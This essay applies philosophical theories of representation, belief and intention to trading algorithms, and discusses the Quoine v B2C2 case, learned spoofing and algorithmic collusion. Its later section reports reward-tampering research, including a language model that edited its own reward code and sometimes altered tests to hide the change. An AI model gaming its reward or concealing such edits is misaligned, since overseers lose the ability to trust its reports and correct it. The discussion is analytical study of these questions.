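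Training a program directly for profit avoids the gap between forecasting well and trading well, but the program may then have little reason to represent much about the market. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) describes a trading program that learned from order-book data with a reward for profit. The program used decision trees rather than a neural network, and its inputs included times, prices and volumes. The researchers then fitted a much simpler policy to imitate the program, and found that most of the program's behaviour reduced to one rule: buy if more shares are waiting at the best bid than at the best ask, and otherwise sell. Following this rule takes only two numbers from the current order book and no estimate of who is trading or why. The rule made money only because the test had no transaction costs.

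An estimate of a hidden state can be useful in more difficult markets. Moret and Lillo first trained a neural network as a market maker in a simulated market where buyers and sellers were balanced. It stayed profitable on average when purchases made up about 40% to 60% of trades, a wider range than the standard quoting formula could handle. But when buying or selling pressure persisted, it built up too large a position in one direction and lost heavily. The version that coped with this pressure took as inputs both a Bayesian estimate of the pressure and a measure of how exposed its own quotes were. Moret and Lillo coded the Bayesian estimate themselves, so this version's success isn't evidence that a network trained for profit would learn to make one.

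## What makes an internal number stand for something outside the program?

An internal number that matches one fact about the market usually matches several, so probes and steering can't settle which of them it is about. In the Bayesian market maker's first example, where the share is worth either 90 or 110, the program raises its estimate of the share's value from 100 to 102 after one purchase. The estimate rises when a message reporting a purchase arrives and when demand is strong. It also moves with the program's own prices, and on average it is higher if the share is worth more. It might therefore be about the data feed, demand, the price or the share's worth.

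A theory of content is supposed to explain what makes an internal number stand for something outside the program. A representation's content is what it represents as being the case, such as that the share is worth 110. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) lists four widely accepted requirements for such a theory: it should fit the way scientists already use the idea of representation, give definite contents to particular internal states, allow for a representation to be wrong, and explain content without assuming it. The last requirement rules out saying that the estimate is about the share's worth because the programmer meant it to be, since that would explain the number's content by the content of the programmer's thoughts.

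### How the estimate could be wrong

An internal state, such as a number in a program, can be wrong only if it represents something, so philosophers test theories of representation by whether they allow for error. The simplest theory, that an internal state represents whatever causes it, fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. If the theory were right, that person's mental state would represent "cats or crumpled paper", and there would have been no mistake.

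A faulty data feed raises the same problem for the market maker. Suppose three customers in a row sell the share, but the feed reports three purchases. The estimate rises to 105.43, when correct data would have lowered it to 94.57. Whether that is an error depends on what the estimate is about.

| If the estimate is about | Then 105.43 is |
|---|---|
| The data feed | Correct, because three purchase messages arrived |
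| Demand | Wrong, because customers were selling |
| The share's worth | Much too high if the share is worth 90, but closer than 94.57, by luck, if it is worth 110 |
| The price | Roughly correct, because the program sets its own prices |

The last row is odd because the program will now buy at 103.85 and sell at 106.70, so its next trade will take place at one of those prices whatever the share is worth. On this reading, the estimate is more like an instruction than a description.

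When the share is worth 90, three customers in a row will still buy by chance 6.4% of the time, which leaves the estimate at 105.43 even with an accurate feed. The estimate is then correct if it is about demand, but as wrong as it was with the faulty feed if it is about the share's worth. Its error is also a matter of degree. The share is never worth exactly 105.43, so the estimate makes sense only as an average over the two possible values.

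### Information and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske explained content, or what something represents, in terms of information. In his definition, an event indicates a state of affairs if, under the right background conditions, that state of affairs has a probability of 1 given the event. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as nothing else rings doorbells in the neighbourhood. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor.

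By this standard, an estimate of 105.43 indicates that the program has received three more purchase messages than sale messages. As long as the feed works, the estimate also indicates that customers have made three more purchases than sales. But it doesn't indicate that the share is worth 110, because the probability of that is only 77%, and no number of purchases would raise it to 100%. The strict definition therefore fits the feed or demand better than the share's worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske hinted at a looser version but didn't develop it.

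An event indicates a state of affairs only if it can't occur without it, so indication alone leaves no room for error. Dretske's solution was that a representation has the function of indicating something, and things can fail to perform their functions. The philosopher Stephen Stich summarises how learning could supply this function. An animal has an internal state that indicates some feature of its surroundings, and conditioning links the state to a movement because the state indicates that feature. From then on, the state has the function of indicating the feature. If the state later occurs without the feature, the animal has made a mistake.

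The market maker has no such history, because a programmer linked its estimate to its prices. On Dretske's account, the estimate therefore lacks the kind of content that could explain what the program does. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes broad agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that causal and informational links are not enough to give an internal state content, and that selection or learning must also give it a function.

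Saying that an internal state has a function doesn't settle whether it stands for something close to the system or something further away. Some sea bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. Someone with a bar magnet can steer them upwards instead, which kills them. When this happens, the bacteria's own magnets are wrong if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The faulty feed poses the same problem.

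Dretske suggested that an internal state represents one definite thing only if its owner can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. A human trader might learn to judge a share from orders, then from accounts, then from the results of a drug trial, all of which are evidence of the share's worth. The market maker can use only orders. Loewer, another philosopher, objected that learning ends at death. The signals a creature ever learned to use then form a complete list, and its internal state might represent only that list.

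### Selection for survival or profit

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that what an internal state represents depends on biological function, and so on why natural selection preserved something. They disagree about what a frog's visual signal represents when the frog snaps at something small, dark and moving. Millikan focuses on the part of the frog that uses the signal. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive only when it caught food, so she concludes that the signal represents food. Neander focuses on the part that produces the signal, and on what selection favoured it for responding to. A fly's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so she concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at an inedible pellet, it has made an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

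The philosopher Pietroski invented a stranger case. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, although the kimu would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

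The moving-average rule raises a similar disagreement. Suppose firms kept using it because it made money, and it made money because investors reacted slowly to good news, so rising prices usually kept rising. On Millikan's approach, the content of a positive trend is that the price will keep rising, which is wrong whenever the price falls instead. On Neander's, the content is that the price has been rising, which is still correct when the price starts to fall.

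If firms have kept market-making programs because their prices avoided losses to better-informed customers, the estimate stands for the share's worth on both theories. The prices avoided those losses because the estimate tended to be close to the share's worth, which is therefore its content on Millikan's theory. It is also the content on Neander's, although demand is a more immediate cause of the estimate. Under a rule Neander intended for perception, if selection favoured responding to a near cause as a means of responding to a distant one, the content is the distant one. This is why people see a chair and not the light it reflects. A share's worth can be the distant cause because, unlike a fly's nutritional value, it affects the signal. Informed customers buy when the share is worth 110. On both theories, the faulty feed's 105.43 is therefore an error if the share is worth 90.

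These answers assume that a program can have the right kind of history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, which gives a network's weights the function of reducing its training error. The paper's main reservation is that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in a direction that reduces the error. This difference seems minor, because Millikan's and Neander's theories depend on why a feature survived, not on how it first arose. Philosophers have extended the idea of selection to learning, and even to how the brain keeps some connections and loses others, but they haven't agreed on how far it can be extended.

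If training counts, the order-message network's record of order-flow imbalance can have content. The record was useful during training because it improved forecasts, so on Millikan's approach a positive value means roughly that more purchases are coming. On Neander's approach, it means that buyers have recently been more active than sellers.

Commercial survival is a weaker case. A firm that keeps profitable programs and deletes the others is selecting among them, but its managers do so on purpose, and a theory that explains content without assuming it cannot rely on their purposes. Bankruptcy could remove bad programs without anyone judging them, but it rarely removes them one at a time. The textbook market maker has no record of commercial survival.

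Suppose instead that the feed had swapped purchases and sales throughout the network's training. The internal state that went with "buy" messages would have tracked sales, and it would have improved the forecasts just as much. On a theory like Neander's, this state correctly represents selling, although an engineer who found the fault might say the network had been wrong all along. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that such theories, including Dretske's and Millikan's, have difficulty allowing for errors that always occur in the same way. In her example, if physical objects turned out to have no colours, all colour experience would be consistently mistaken.

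### Demand or the share's worth?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that an internal state's function could never determine exactly what the state represents. If flies are the only small, dark, moving things around a frog, then detecting flies is as useful to the frog as detecting small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that natural selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function.

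This reply doesn't help when several steps in a chain contributed. In Neander's example, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. This increases its oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture. Each step helped to preserve the gene. Similarly, the market maker's estimate keeps count of messages, which lets it track demand, which lets it track the share's worth, which prevents losses. Neander's rule and Millikan's focus on use are attempts to choose one link. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen such attempts, and says this problem has done much to convince people that the whole approach may be doomed.

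Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, chooses by asking what explains a system's success at a task. In the definition that the philosopher Egan quotes, a task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly. The outcome must also have been stabilised by a process such as learning or natural selection, or be one that the system was designed to produce. An internal state represents something if it has an exploitable relation to features of the environment that matter to the task, and the system processes it by an algorithm crucial to its performance.

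The market maker meets these conditions on its first day, because its programmer designed it to quote prices at which it breaks even. The estimate's correlation with the share's worth directly explains why the market maker breaks even at those prices. The estimate also correlates with the messages, but that correlation explains the result only because the messages are evidence of the share's worth.

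The program's arithmetic supports this choice. A purchase multiplies the odds of the higher value by 1.5 only because the programmer assumed that one customer in five is informed. If half were informed, the factor would be 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. A program that only measured demand would not need the fraction of informed customers.

A theory of representation that allows for design also helps with systems that have no past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses an imaginary being with a person's internal organisation but no evolutionary history. Its internal states would represent nothing under a purely evolutionary theory, but on Shea's view they could come to represent things once the being had learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure.

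Shea also requires that the system itself can use the information. He cites an experiment in which Katz and colleagues used a drug to suppress a brain signal that many neuroscientists had thought important for a task, and behaviour didn't change. Steering is a similar check. The order-message network passed it, so its record of imbalance can count as a step in forecasting the next message.

### Maps and detectors

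The exploitable relation in Shea's theory can be a correlation or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside. On a street map, for example, the distances between dots match the distances between places, so a driver can use them to compare routes.

A trading firm's copy of an order book also has this kind of correspondence. Its entries are in the same order as the queue at the exchange, so a program can add up the shares ahead of its own offer to find out how many must trade first. If no part of the program used the order of the entries, the match would still exist, but it would not give the entries content.

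The philosopher William Ramsey accepts map-like representations but objects to calling mere detectors representations. When the water in a tank rises, it lifts a float, which closes a valve. An engineer can explain this without saying that the float represents the water level, because the float only passes on an effect. The trend in the moving-average rule passes the effect of prices on to orders in much the same way.

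The market maker is harder to classify. A programmer could write a version that looked up its two prices in a table, using only the number of purchases minus the number of sales. That number would be a detector like the float. The original program does something more like using a map, because it calculates its prices by comparing what would happen after a purchase with what would happen after a sale. By Ramsey's standard, two programs could always quote the same prices while only one contained a representation.

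### Is a useful description enough?

The computer scientist John McCarthy attributed beliefs to machines based more on whether the description was useful than on the machine's history. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) attributes three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He considers it legitimate to attribute a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, understand or repair the machine.

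When it was too hot upstairs in his home, McCarthy considered whether a thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there. The real fault was a stuck valve. Similarly, an engineer who finds the market maker bidding 103.85 for a share worth 90 could say that it falsely believes customers have been buying, and would know to check the feed before the pricing code. McCarthy doesn't think a thermostat understands the concept "too cold". He says the structure of that phrase belongs to human language, not to the thermostat.

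In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that requiring a precise definition for every possible case would unfairly destroy them. On this view, it is less urgent to decide whether the algorithm's number stands for demand or for the share's worth.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly, rather than predicting its behaviour from the laws of physics or from its design.

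Dennett uses a story about stockbrokers to answer the worry that whether something has beliefs then depends only on the observer. Martians with perfect knowledge of physics could predict exactly how a broker's fingers and vocal cords would move in ordering 500 shares of General Motors, without thinking of anyone as having beliefs. But they would miss the fact that countless other movements, by countless other people, would also have been ways of ordering 500 shares and would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that the intentional stance reveals a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone adopts the stance.

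The theory may still seem to attribute beliefs to too many things, since even a lectern always behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. His later essay "Real Patterns" (1991) gives a more general answer: a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. "She ordered 500 shares" replaces an enormous list of movements, but attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't shorten the description of its behaviour.

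By this test, the intentional stance adds little to an understanding of the market maker, because Bayes' rule and a few numbers predict its prices exactly. It is more useful for the order-message network, which is much more complicated. Mohl and colleagues write that steering "writes a belief into the recurrent state", the network's running store of numbers. Describing the steered network as expecting buying correctly predicts how its forecast of the next message changes, but not the stream of orders it goes on to generate. Because the description works for only one message, it is weak grounds for calling the network a believer.

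Dennett also explains why the beliefs of simple systems have so little content. A thermostat's mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. The market maker's calculation would work just as well for a doctor estimating the probability of a disease from a series of imperfect tests. If a designer gave the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it could work in fewer and fewer other settings, and its states would become more specifically about heat in that room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

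### Borrowed meaning

John Searle thought that this missed the difference between minds and machines. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes, he calls McCarthy's claim about thermostats his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers. In Searle's view, thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that they are about things in their own right. Words, maps and computer states have only borrowed, or derived, intentionality, because they are about things only through the people who make and use them. (His best-known argument, the Chinese room, concerns language.)

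The philosopher John Haugeland also discussed this distinction, although Dennett counts him among those who doubt that original intentionality exists. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) illustrates the distinction with an encyclopedia. Putting its text into a computer that answers questions would make the encyclopedia easier to use, but the answers would still seem to get their meaning from people.

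Their other example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which it cannot distinguish from quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but an American quarter now counts as a fake. Similarly, the market maker's number comes to stand for something else when a firm assigns the program to another company's shares. If the number's intentionality is only borrowed, the faulty feed causes an error only because the firm wants an estimate of the share's worth. The same objection applies to Shea's appeal to design, since the content could come from the designer's purpose.

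Dennett accepts that the machine's intentionality is derived, but says the same of people's. His example is a shopper who forgets to bring a list and remembers the items instead. The memory guides the shopping just as the written list would have, and Dennett thinks it has exactly the same status. A defender of Searle can reply that the list needs a reader who knows what "milk" means, while the memory belongs to someone who already does. The example shows that a list and a memory can do the same job, but it doesn't show that they get their meaning in the same way.

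The order-message network is harder for the borrowed view to explain than the market maker. Nobody designed any part of it to record order-flow imbalance, and the record affected the forecasts without anyone having to know about it or interpret it. Either this record was about nothing until Mohl and colleagues labelled it, or its content came from training. Searle could consistently choose the first option and say that the network merely contained a useful correlation. But meaning would then play no part in explaining why the forecasts work, and Shea's reason for speaking of content at all is that it helps explain such success.

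### Verdicts on three systems

The table applies each view to programs that the view's author did not discuss. For the order-message network, it covers only the record of order-flow imbalance. The entries for Millikan and Neander on the first two programs are based on the assumption that firms kept those programs because they made money or avoided losses.

| View | Moving-average rule: the trend | Bayesian market maker: the estimate | Order-message network: the imbalance |
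|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No content that explains behaviour, because the rule doesn't learn | The same, because a programmer set its role | Recent imbalance, if training counts as learning and indication can be imperfect |
| Millikan | The price will keep rising | The share's worth | More purchases are coming |
| Neander | The price has been rising | The share's worth, if some customers are informed | Recent imbalance |
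| Shea | The price has been rising, if the designed task is to buy after rises | The share's worth | Recent imbalance, as a step towards a forecast |
| Ramsey | Nothing, because it is only a detector | The share's worth, if the program calculates its prices and doesn't look them up | Unclear, because nobody has shown that it works like part of a map |
| Dennett | Almost nothing, because a simple formula predicts the orders | The share's worth, in a very thin sense | Buying is likely, but only for the next message |
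| Searle | Whatever its users take it to mean | The share's worth, but only to its users | Nothing until researchers gave it a label |

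## Can a trading algorithm know, want or intend anything?

One person may believe that a share is worth 110, another may hope that it is, and a third may intend to push its price there. Philosophers call these states attitudes and distinguish them by their roles. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire or an intention leads its owner to change it. Representing a share's worth does not by itself amount to having any of these attitudes, so the Bayesian market maker's estimate could represent that worth without the program knowing or wanting anything. Courts and regulators still have to address the question, because the law on mistakes, manipulation and collusion depends on what traders know and intend.

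### Who knew that the price was wrong?

On 19 April 2017, a program owned by the market maker B2C2 sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. Quoine, the Singapore exchange that hosted the 13 trades, cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces the price to a password change Quoine had made six days before the trades. The change cut Quoine's own program, which did about 98% of the market making on the exchange, off from prices elsewhere, so it stopped placing orders. As the remaining orders ran out, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's.

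B2C2's program normally built its own copy of the order book from the 20 best orders on the exchange and calculated its prices from that copy. It could not run on an empty book, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, had made it add a "virtual" offer to sell at 10 bitcoin. This offer existed only in the program's copy of the book, and the later steps of the calculation used it like any other price. The procedure did not compare the 10 bitcoin with prices elsewhere. Knowing a fact requires at least representing it, so there is no good reason to say the program knew its price was absurd.

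The court still had to decide whose knowledge counted. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side made a basic mistake about its terms and the other side knew. Courts can also step in if the other side only ought to have known, provided it behaved unconscionably. Nobody at either firm was aware of the trades until they were over, so the trial judge decided in 2019 to examine the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. The judge reasoned that the relevant knowledge for a kitchen blender belongs to the person who puts in the ingredients and starts it, while for trading software it belongs to the person who made it work as it did.

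Four of the five appeal judges agreed, but they extended the period up to the moment of the trade. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake and left the program running to profit from it could rely on their earlier innocence. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such mistakes. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

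The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought that the trades should be reversible. His test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen of B2C2 gave his own reaction in an email at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority considered his approach artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without anyone checking the terms first.

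The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and added that it did just what its programmer had told it to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* similarly links giving the same output with applying pre-programmed rules. But a neural network with fixed weights can also give the same output every time, even though no programmer chose that output. Only the programmer's choice of output justifies examining the programmer's state of mind. Boonen's reasons for typing in 10 explain why the program's asking price was 10, but if a network had arrived at 10 through training, there might be no such reasons.

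The law firm Kingsley Napley similarly said of the 2019 judgment that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court has expressed confidence that courts used to finding the "governing mind of a corporation" will be able to do the same for robots. *Explainable machine learning* (2020), an article from the Society for Computers and Law, noted that no UK court had yet had to do so.

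The comparison with corporations may not help much, since a court can usually find a corporation's knowledge in one of its people. Two parts of the Singapore judgment would carry over to a trained program more easily, and neither requires attributing knowledge to the program. Mance's test doesn't depend on why the program quoted its price, and the majority's longer period covers a firm that learns what its program is doing and lets it continue.

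### Orders placed to be cancelled

Intention causes more difficulty than knowledge because it is sometimes the only difference between a crime and ordinary trading. In spoofing, for example, a trader who wants to buy 100 shares when the best bid is 20.5 and the best ask is 20.6 might offer 5,000 shares for sale at 20.7. Other programs react to the apparent selling pressure by lowering their prices. The trader then buys 100 shares at 20.5, saving 10 in total, and cancels the large offer. But an honest market maker might send the exchange the same messages, offering 5,000 shares at 20.7, buying 100 when the price dropped, and withdrawing the offer to quote a lower price.

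The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A ban on all cancelling would stop normal market making, since traders cancel most of their orders. When a person designs the trading program, its design can be evidence of that intent. The first criminal trial under this rule ended in 2015 with the conviction of the futures trader Michael Coscia. The programmer who had built his software testified that its large orders were meant as a decoy.

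A program trained to maximize profit might learn the same pattern without anyone designing it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out conditions under which a learning market maker will place orders that manipulate the order book. They treat spoofing as the special case in which the market maker prefers these orders to go unfilled. That preference is a property of the program's objective and strategy, and researchers can examine it without asking whether the program has a mind.

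Whether such a program intends to cancel depends on how it chooses its orders. One program might have learned only two separate habits, placing a large offer in some market conditions and cancelling it in others. When it places the offer, nothing inside it represents the later cancellation. Another program might use a transition model to compare sequences of actions, and choose "offer, wait for the price to fall, buy, cancel" because that sequence earns the most. This second program places the offer because of a plan that includes cancelling it. That is close to what people mean by an intention, at least if intending requires no awareness.

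Both programs could send identical orders, so the exchange's records might not be enough to tell them apart. Researchers with access to the network could look for a representation of the coming cancellation when the program places the large offer. If they used steering to remove that representation and the program stopped placing the offer, that would be evidence of a plan. They could also change the simulated market so that cancelling became impossible. A planner with an accurate model should stop at once, while a program with only the two habits would keep placing the offer until losses retrained it.

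Prosecutors are unlikely to have evidence of a plan inside a program, and even convincing evidence of one would not show that a person had the required intent. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation partly avoids this problem because it also covers orders likely to give false or misleading signals about supply or demand. If a program learned to spoof only by being rewarded for profit, a rule about effects is easier to apply than a rule about intent, but it could also cover honest orders that mislead people.

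### Collusion without an agreement

Traders can also make money by agreeing, even tacitly, to hold back. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several informed traders know what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on this knowledge, the price moves close to that value and little profit remains. If they all trade cautiously, they earn more in total, but each could make a quick gain at the others' expense by trading heavily. Human colluders usually need to communicate to resist this temptation.

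The simulated traders could not communicate. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving profit $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the new experience and $\gamma$ is the weight on future profits. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries one at random, and does so less often as training goes on. The state consisted of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. The table had no entries for who the other traders were or what they might be thinking.

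The traders nevertheless learned to earn more than they would have in normal competition. When prices contained little random noise, they traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved moderately with the asset's value. After a large move, they all traded heavily for a while, which cut everyone's profits, and then became cautious again. In economic theory, rational colluders punish a cheat this way when they can detect cheating only through prices. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

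In noisier markets, the traders came to trade cautiously for a different reason, called "artificial stupidity" in the paper. Suppose a program's table values heavy trading at 10, which is its true average profit, and cautious trading at 9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, and ignoring future profits, a single unlucky loss of 10 reduces the entry for heavy trading to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Cautious trading now has the higher value, so the program seldom tries heavy trading again and the entry stays too low. A lucky profit of 30 would raise the entry to 12, but the program would then keep trading heavily and later results would bring the entry back towards 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Heavy trading has the more variable results, so all the traders tend to stop doing it.

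In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say themselves that there was no agreement, communication or intent. The dispute is partly about the word, because Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results, as profits above the competitive level that each trader could briefly increase by a deviation that harms the others. They expect antitrust law to miss this behaviour because it focuses on communication and shared intent, even though the harm to other investors is the same.

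Brown's objection is strong against the traders that became cautious through bad luck, since none of them was holding back because the others were. The case of punishment is less clear, because heavy trading after a large price move does make cheating unprofitable. Among people, the threat of punishment works through beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as "they will think I cheated". The March 2025 version of the paper says that AI traders' decisions do not involve such higher-order beliefs. An entry in a trader's table can make it respond as if to a threat, even if the trader has no representation of anyone who could make one.

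Experiments can show which process produced high profits, though the profits alone can't. In the simulations, reducing the noise made collusion through punishment more profitable and collusion through bad luck less profitable. Giving more weight to future profits also strengthened the first kind but had little effect on the second, as one would expect if only the first depends on how much cheating would reduce later profits. These were small programs in an artificial market, and Dou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

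### Wealth or a higher number?

The profit-trained trader appears to want money, but its reward is a number that the training software stores in a register, a small piece of computer memory. As long as the software is reliable, the number goes up exactly when the trader makes a profit, so its successful trades cannot show whether it aims at the money or the number, if it aims at either.

A program that aims at wealth should act differently from one that aims at the highest number in the register if it can edit the register. Suppose a trade would raise the money in its account from 100 to 102 and the register would record a reward of 2. The program could instead write a reward of 1,000,000 into the register and leave the account at 100. It should make the trade if it aims at wealth, but edit the register if it aims at the highest number.

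Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme version of this choice in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own observations however it likes. Their agents were mathematical ideals with unlimited computing power. They argued that an agent maximising its expected reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward forever. A goal-seeking agent would also use the box if its goal was defined by what it observed, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to make its observations easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because observations it had made up would teach it nothing new.

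This result depends on defining success by the agent's inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, 2021) examines ways to remove the incentive to tamper. One is to build an agent that judges possible futures by its present reward function. Suppose that function measures the money in the account. The agent will then give a low score to a future in which it has rewritten the function to give a million for doing nothing, because the account will contain no more money. But if the function measures only the reported balance, the agent can still score well by falsifying the report. To aim at wealth itself, it needs an estimate of the real balance that it can distinguish from the report, and a transition model that predicts that editing the report won't change the real balance.

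Wealth is an unusual target because money also depends on records. Editing the firm's own copy of its bank balance would make nobody richer. But if the program altered the bank's record and the bank accepted the change, the firm could spend the money until someone discovered the fraud. A system that aimed at wealth would therefore have to represent, at least roughly, which records people honour.

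All these arguments assume that the agent chooses actions by their expected reward, but a trained network need not do that. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward is better understood as what shapes a network during training. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations may contain no representation of reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but people mostly want other things, such as food and company, rather than more descendants.

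In Gufler and colleagues' trader, the reward adjusts the weights of the network that chooses how much to invest, but it is not one of that network's inputs. The network's only output is the fraction to invest, so it cannot edit anything. If engineers added an edit button after training, the network would have no tendency to press it. If they added the button before training and the network pressed it while exploring at random, the enormous reward would make the network more likely to press it again. Knowing that the trader was "trained to maximise reward" is therefore not enough to tell whether it would edit the register, because that depends on what happened during training.

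A model that learns to game tests can also go on to edit its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could get a high score by gaming the test, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never practised. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of these it also altered the code's tests in a way that hid the change. A model without this training never did it in 100,000 trials. Such a low rate is still hard to reconcile with a steady desire for a higher reward, because a system with that desire should have taken nearly every chance.

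Nothing in the profit-trained trader's training distinguished wealth from the number, and it has never had to choose between them. It may simply have a policy that tends to increase both. Saying that it wants wealth would be more informative if it could find new ways to gain wealth when someone blocked the old ones. A network that can only change one fraction has little chance to show that flexibility.

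### How little agency is enough?

Some philosophers think a system can be an agent without having beliefs and desires like a person's. Butlin (2024) argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, because they interact with their surroundings and feedback makes them act in ways that serve a goal. Butlin also thinks that systems which use a model of their surroundings to search through possible futures can properly be said to act for reasons.

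By this standard, the moving-average rule is not an agent, because the results of its trades never change how it trades. The profit-trained trader is a minimal agent, at least while it is learning. It does not act for reasons in Butlin's sense unless its network has learned to search ahead, which nobody has shown. The Q-learning traders are also minimal agents, at least while they are learning, but they do not act for reasons, because they look up the largest number in a table instead of searching through possible futures. A program that chose to spoof by comparing sequences of orders would act for reasons, so Butlin's distinction is also useful for the question of intent.

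*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) describes agency with a profile rather than a single threshold. It rates systems on how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how far they can plan and whether they act for reasons. A trading program can have a very uneven profile. B2C2's program ran without supervision and moved a large sum of money, so it was fairly autonomous and affected the world directly, but it could not plan. The language-model trader may be able to write a plan for a whole year and still need a customer's approval for each trade. The program that can do more damage may therefore have less of what people normally call a mind.

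### Cognition without consciousness

In *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles uses the idea of cognition, which is broader than agency and separate from thought. Thought belongs to conscious creatures, while cognition also includes processes below awareness in people and animals, and processes in devices that respond flexibly to information. Such processes have what Hayles calls an "intention toward" something. A phone searching for a signal, for example, has an intention toward joining the network. A glacier has none, since the forces acting on it are enough to predict where it will go.

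Hayles's main case is the ecology of trading algorithms that respond to each other too quickly for people to follow, but a simpler example comes from Amazon. One seller's program priced a biology book at 1.27 times a rival's price, and the rival's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.267. About 49 rounds would raise the price from $199 to the $23.7 million it reached after ten days. Hayles remarks that a person with a wider knowledge of the world would have seen that this price was ridiculous.

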